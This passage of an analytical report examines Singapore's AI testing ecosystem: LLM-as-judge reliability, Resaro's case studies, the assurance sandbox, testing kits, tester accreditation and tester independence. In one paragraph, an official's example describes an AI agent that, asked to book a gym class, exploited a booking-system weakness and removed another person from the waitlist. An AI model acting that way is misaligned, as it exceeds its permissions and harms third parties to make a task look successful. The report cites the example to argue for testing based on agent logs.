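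The definition of a hallucination includes omissions, but the faithfulness and contradiction metrics are both based on what a passage states. Prompt alignment would catch a missing fact only if the instructions required it. The published metrics therefore cover omissions poorly, even without accounting for the rebuilt source.

Later research suggests that a general-purpose judge would not have filled the gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in notes of medical consultations and tested whether judges scored each damaged note below the intact one. Across eight judge designs, judges got 79 to 94 per cent of pairs right when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Rewording the prompt and taking repeated votes did not produce a usable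 detector.

Listing the facts in the source first and then checking the note for each one worked better. The more sensitive version flagged 37 per cent of notes with omissions, so it still missed most of them, and it also flagged 6 per cent of intact notes. For a study report, a tester could make the list from the original tables, because a list made from the finished report would leave out any facts the report had omitted.

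Two other studies support this. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the best judge scored 0.56 at separating complete from incomplete medical answers in one dataset, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 33 per cent of those flagged by a pipeline using GPT-5-mini as the judge, and 56 per cent of those flagged by a purpose-built detector.

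### Was the judge "generally reliable"?

The case study concludes from the manual review that the judge was "generally reliable" at identifying factual inconsistencies, hallucinations and departures from the prompt. A few edge cases needed further checks against the source, and the case study recommends prompts tailored to the subject. It doesn't report how many passages the judge flagged or how many flags were correct.

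The conclusion is plausible for the flags that people checked. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 17 of which used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In the 13 studies it compared on agreement with experts, LLM judges agreed with the experts 66 to 96 per cent of the time, with a median of 83 per cent. Agreement was generally higher on well-defined tasks with explicit criteria, and checking a number against a table fits that description better than judging a conclusion does.

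Experts also disagree with each other. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's ratings with those of two radiologists and found agreement of 0.55 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.53. On a task like that, a model used as a judge can agree with experts as much as they agree with each other and still be unreliable.

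Combining judges or using a stronger one helps only partly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a majority vote of three models reached about 81 per cent accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries. The summaries were chosen because automatic detectors had often disagreed about them. When Masimov and colleagues gave the 606 flagged claims to GPT-5.4, a stronger model than their original judge, it confirmed 82 per cent of the true hallucinations but repeated 113 of the first judge's 235 outright mistakes.

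### How other testers in the pilot evaluated output

The AI Verify Foundation's main report gives two sets of figures for how testers evaluated output in the 17 use cases:

| Method | Use cases, according to the table | Use cases, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 14 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 13 | 14 |
| Rule-based logic | 9 | 10 |
| Word-overlap or similarity measures | 5 | No figure |
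| Other models as judges | 4 | 4 |

The text appears to have swapped the figures for human review and judge models. The difference for rule-based logic has no obvious explanation. Whichever figures are correct, Resaro's approach to iRAP was typical of the pilot, and its rule-based comparison of facts for FinMate was less typical.

Testers differed more in how they checked their judges. The main report recommends monitoring for "silent failures" and "extensive human calibration", which means comparing the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts. Verify AI used statistical models to check the judge in its test of a road safety chatbot. In a guest article, Leigh Bates of PwC advises having experts test a smaller sample of scenarios to check that the judge works as intended. Bates also warns that a judge may be biased if it belongs to the same model family as the application, although PwC had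 not seen this in its own tests. The iRAP case study does not name the model that writes the drafts, so readers cannot assess that risk.

### Four weeks of work and limited access

MSD's business and product teams spent about two weeks securing approvals for access to the trial data, although the trial was already public. Resaro spent about a week extracting and structuring the data by hand, and another week running the tests and reviewing the flags. Computing costs were insignificant.

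Confidentiality rules also limited what other testers could see, including the model's instructions and even the application. Ten testers used their own platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network at short notice. They could instead connect from outside or use a set of anonymised records. MSD restricted Resaro's access to iRAP's programming interface, and the tests ran in a secure staging environment. MSD shared its proprietary prompt library, so it mainly restricted access to the data and the running system.

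The restrictions also limited the kinds of test Resaro could run. If it had controlled the inputs, it could have changed a detail in a table and checked whether the draft changed too. Paschali and colleagues did this with radiology reports, replacing words such as "mild" with "severe". Even the best of their six models failed to reflect 24 per cent of the changed anatomical terms in its summaries. The case study acknowledges that the limits on access and synthetic data reduced the scope for testing robustness. It also describes the use of real data as a deliberate choice, because each trial has its own design and terminology.

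The case study answers concerns about its narrow scope by saying that one report contained enough pairs of source and output for a meaningful evaluation, and that "even limited-scope testing can yield valuable insights". That is fair for the test method, because Resaro learned that it could automate the comparison and that its original plan depended on data it could not get. The argument is much weaker for iRAP's general accuracy. Even a thousand passages from one report would share a trial design, a disease and a set of tables, and iRAP might handle a cancer trial with several treatment groups differently. The case study advises outside testers to confirm access rights and data flows before they design a test. For a tool like iRAP, that means getting the deployer to agree to release the original protocol and tables, or to let the tester work with them on the deployer's own systems.

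## Resaro's accreditation and Singapore's voluntary market for AI testing

Companies in the 2025 pilot wanted a way to tell good testers from bad ones. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) recorded four requests: an accreditation framework, shared practices, industry standards and more automation. Resaro was among those asking for accreditation. Its representative Miguel Fernandes argued in the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* that formally accrediting vendors and their methods could help ensure consistency. For some participants, consistency meant that two testers examining the same system should get the same result.

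### From the pilot to the Sandbox

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and has no end date. A test can last up to three months and ends in a published case study, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Testing the application must teach the organisers something new. The Sandbox is mainly a matching service that comes with guidance. Despite its name, it provides neither a software environment for running tests nor regulatory approval.

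The results stay as private as they were in the pilot. Participants publish limited details but not scores, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview*, and regulators see the results only if a participant asks them to and the regulators agree.

By May 2026, the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts them from February 2025, so the total includes the pilot's 17. The recap lists the other 13. AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering tested three each, Vulcan two and Resaro one. These four firms, which all later received accreditation, tested nine of the 13.

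### The two Starter Kits

IMDA released a draft of its Starter Kit for language-model applications in May 2025 and took comments until 25 June. The final version, dated January 2026, added bias in decision-making to the draft's four risks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* also advises companies on how much testing they need and what scores are good enough before launch.

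On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a second kit for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026):

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design tests for them.
3. Analyse the results and the logs of what the agent did.
4. Keep monitoring the agent and retest it.

In one of Ng's examples, an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place, and not the logs, could have counted that as a success. The kit therefore covers the agent's tools, the information it accessed, the decisions it made along the way, whether it respected permissions and whether its safeguards worked, as Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms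 test AI agents* (2026). IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell agents.

Both kits are guidance, so two competent testers could follow the same kit and still choose different questions and metrics. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposed standard builds on the AI Verify toolkit and the first Starter Kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

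### How the accreditation programme works

Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. Companies that want proper testing "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?", she said, as quoted by Nurdianah Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. The programme is for firms that sell testing of generative AI as a service, not just testing software. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five checks:

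- **Technical:** whether the firm can deliver the specific testing services it claims, judged against guidelines such as the first Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Financial:** whether the firm's finances are sustainable.
- **Operational:** whether it has the staff and capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope:** whether its declared business matches its real capabilities.

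The commitment to do business in Singapore reflects the programme's other aim of building a local testing industry, and has little to do with competence. For the same reason, the Foundation charges no application or accreditation fees and may introduce accredited firms to customers. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply for renewal and meet the standards in force at that time.

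Ng stressed that the Foundation accredits each firm for specific competencies, not for testing every type of AI system. Accreditation also does not certify any product as safe. A test by an accredited firm covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later updates, newly emerging risks, differences between deployments or problems in connections to other companies' systems. If a deployer replaces the underlying language model a week after the test, the report no longer describes the product in use.

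IMDA writes the guidance, its subsidiary accredits the testers, and private firms do the testing. Deployers choose whether to commission a test and are still responsible for the risks that remain.

### What Resaro's accreditation covers

Ng named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the pilot. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young had also shown interest in May, but whether they applied is not known. Applications were due to open in the third quarter. If they opened on schedule, the assessments took at most three and a half months.

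The AI Verify Foundation announced that the firms had demonstrated competency "in their accredited AI testing services", which implies that each firm has its own list of accredited services. Resaro's list is not public. It is also not known whether the Foundation's own staff, IMDA or outside experts carry out the assessments.

The missing scope is the more serious gap for a customer. A hospital that wants an AI agent tested cannot tell whether Resaro's accreditation covers agents, medical applications or neither. The programme page mentions only the first Starter Kit, so the agentic kit may not have been part of the first round.

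### The AI Solutions Quality Index

Accreditation helps a buyer choose a tester, but the buyer still has to make sense of the test results. Resaro proposes a format for them, the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), in *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a joint report with Partnership on AI. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose 145 partners include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. The two organisations launched the report in Singapore on 19 May 2026, according to Resaro (2026), the day after Teo announced AI TAP. Resaro led the writing, so the report is partly a case for the company's own method.

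The report compares buying AI with buying a car. A car buyer can look up crash-test ratings and stopping distances from independent sources, while an AI buyer usually gets a demonstration and a benchmark score for the model.

To build an index, the tester and the client first define what the system is for and what "good" means in that setting. They then write roughly 15 quality indicators in plain language, each with five levels from A to E. The tester links every indicator to technical tests that can run automatically, then reports a level for each indicator. The index has no overall score because combining accuracy with resistance to attack, for example, would mean "adding up apples and oranges".

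A graded result leaves more of the decision to the deployer than a pass or fail does. Suppose a tax office is choosing between two chatbots, and A is the best grade and C the lowest pass. The first gets a B for accuracy and a C for resisting prompt injection. The second gets a C and an A. Both pass, but the office might prefer the first for trusted staff and the second for a public website. The office still has to make a yes-or-no decision, but it can set a different minimum grade for each indicator and each use.

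Grades have their own weakness, since someone has to set the boundaries. If a B means 85 to 95 per cent accuracy, a system at 94 per cent gets the same grade as one at 86 per cent but a lower grade than one at 96 per cent. Small tests make this worse. For a system that answers 94 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 88 to 97 per cent. That range includes parts of both A and B, and a report that gave only the letter would hide this uncertainty.

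Tailoring the index to each use also limits comparison. A buyer can compare two legal assistants tested on the same index, but a B grade on a hospital's index and a B on a bank's may have little in common. The report promises both tailoring and comparability, but comparability would require shared indexes for common uses. Resaro is preparing ASQI for standardisation at ETSI, a European standards body, which could help.

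The report's most detailed example comes from Germany, where the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg had Resaro test a chatbot that answered questions about crime statistics, weeks before a state election. The test used 12 indicators, and ministry staff could look up individual prompts to see where the chatbot performed poorly. According to the report, the results gave the minister a solid basis for the decision to launch, but it does not give the levels the chatbot achieved.

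### The legal and medical cases

One of the report's other two cases is a question-and-answer system for lawyers on an unnamed research platform. It closely matches LawNet AI, the Singapore Academy of Law's system, which Resaro tested in the Sandbox and describes in *Grounding Legal Research*. The two accounts are almost certainly about the same test, since both cover whether answers are correct and complete, whether the system leaks confidential instructions, and whether it replies consistently to repeated or reworded questions.

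Resaro measured faithfulness again, this time against the sources the system had retrieved. It also measured correctness, the share of claims in a reference answer that appear in the system's answer.

In an invented example, a model answer to a question about breach of contract makes five claims. The system retrieves an outdated case and makes four claims. The case supports all four, so faithfulness is 4/4, or 100 per cent. Only two match claims in the model answer, so correctness is 2/5, or 40 per cent. A tester who measured only faithfulness would miss the problem.

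The unnamed legal system was a similar case. It scored high on faithfulness but often failed to find the most relevant sources in its own database, so the engineers could concentrate on the search step instead of on accuracy in general. This finding is more useful than anything published about FinMate or iRAP, and it is good evidence for testing the parts of an application separately.

Resaro's article about LawNet AI, a summary that links to a longer case study, does not mention weak retrieval. If the two tests are the same, Resaro described the fault where it left the client unnamed and omitted it from the article that names the client. The LawNet AI article offers two useful lessons about method. General-purpose synthetic questions can fail to account for newer decisions that replace older ones, and a small change in the framing of a legal question can change the correct answer. The second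 lesson complicates Resaro's own consistency test, because a system that answers a reworded question differently may be right.

The report's last case concerns software that picks out abnormal chest X-rays at polyclinics so that radiologists can read them sooner. The contents page lists a case on maritime surveillance in its place. Polyclinics are part of Singapore's public health system, but the report names neither the country nor the healthcare provider. Resaro compared the software with a practising radiologist on sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays flagged, and specificity, the share of normal X-rays not flagged.

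The main question was where to set the threshold. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the software might flag 90 of them at one setting, along with 90 normal ones. At a more cautious setting, it might flag 98 abnormal and 270 normal X-rays. The cautious setting misses eight fewer abnormal X-rays but adds 180 normal ones to the urgent pile, which delays everyone in it. The right choice depends on how quickly a radiologist will look at the unflagged X-rays.

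The evaluation led to a pilot at one polyclinic. The report doesn't give the sensitivity, specificity or number of X-rays, and it has no numerical results for any of its three cases. Comparison with a single radiologist would also be an unreliable standard, since radiologists often disagree.

### How independent is Resaro?

Resaro is a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, which accredits it, and has a vote on the direction of the Foundation's tools. A Resaro staff member publicly asked for accreditation, and the Foundation thanked unnamed industry partners for helping to shape the scheme. Resaro also tested LawNet, whose AI search runs on IMDA's GPT-Legal Q&A, according to *Introducing*, LawNet's announcement of the platform's fourth version. If the search still ran on that model at the time of the test, Resaro was checking a product built on IMDA's model, in a programme IMDA helps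 to run, before the Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, accredited Resaro.

There is no evidence that these ties affected the decision. The other four accredited firms are not premier members, so a seat on the Governing Committee was not a requirement. The committee's published role does not include judging applications. But outsiders cannot check how the Foundation handled the conflict, because it has not named the assessors and its programme page mentions no rule barring members from decisions about themselves or their competitors.

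A more ordinary problem is that clients pay for the tests, which affects all five firms. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) distinguishes assurers under contract to a developer or deployer from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. Resaro's commercial testing belongs to the contracted group. According to its sales page, *Prove It. Ship It*, the client supplies a description of the use, access to the system and "seed test data", and says which governance framework it is interested in. Resaro promises "independent evidence" for boards, clients and regulators. A client can influence such a test even when both sides are honest. If the client's sample questions are all short and well written, the test may never include the rambling ones that real customers send.

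The programme has some safeguards. Because the Foundation charges no fees, it does not earn more by accepting weak applicants. The documented scope should discourage firms from claiming skills they lack, and firms could lose their accreditation at the yearly renewal.

Singapore could also have used an accreditor with fewer ties to the firms, such as the Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body. The council already has a scheme for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). That scheme does not cover technical testing, so the council would have needed new expertise. The Foundation already had that expertise, partly because it works so closely with testers.

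### Voluntary or mandatory testing

The Foundation defends AI TAP as part of a "practical, risk-based approach" that maximises innovation and adoption with appropriate guardrails. In a statement carried by Singapore's economic development agency, EDB (2026), it also said that technical testing was in short supply and that there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. A law requiring outside tests in 2026 would have sent every deployer to a small group of firms using guidance that was only months old. Teo adds that companies may prefer to build AI in a place with a trusted and well-governed industry.

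Resaro and Partnership on AI make some of the best arguments for compulsory testing. Their report points out that a poorly tested system can harm people outside the organisation that deployed it. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore buy too little testing. The report also argues that an AI vendor who refuses to provide evidence of quality "loses nothing", because buyers have no means to demand better. Cars got independent ratings through standards bodies, testing organisations and "regulatory mandates", and the two organisations want the same for AI. An earlier report in their series recommends the milder step of making assurance a condition of government contracts and funding. Resaro would gain business from any of these measures, but that does not weaken the argument about harm to outsiders.

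The European Union's AI Act goes further for some uses by letting accredited bodies assess whether high-risk biometric systems, such as those for remote identification and emotion recognition, comply with the law. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited the testing company Dekra for this work, according to Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, and BSI, the British standards company, has a similar accreditation. Clients pay these assessors too, so a legal requirement would not by itself settle whether testers in Singapore are independent.

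A smaller step would be for Singapore to require any company that advertises a test to publish the test's date, scope and main results, without requiring anyone to commission one. At present, a deployer can advertise a good result and keep a bad one to itself, so a customer learns very little from reading that an accredited firm tested a product. Under a disclosure rule, some companies might stop mentioning their tests, and others might avoid testing for fear of pressure to publish. The Sandbox's promise of confidentiality avoids that problem, but customers then learn only what the deployer chooses to tell them.
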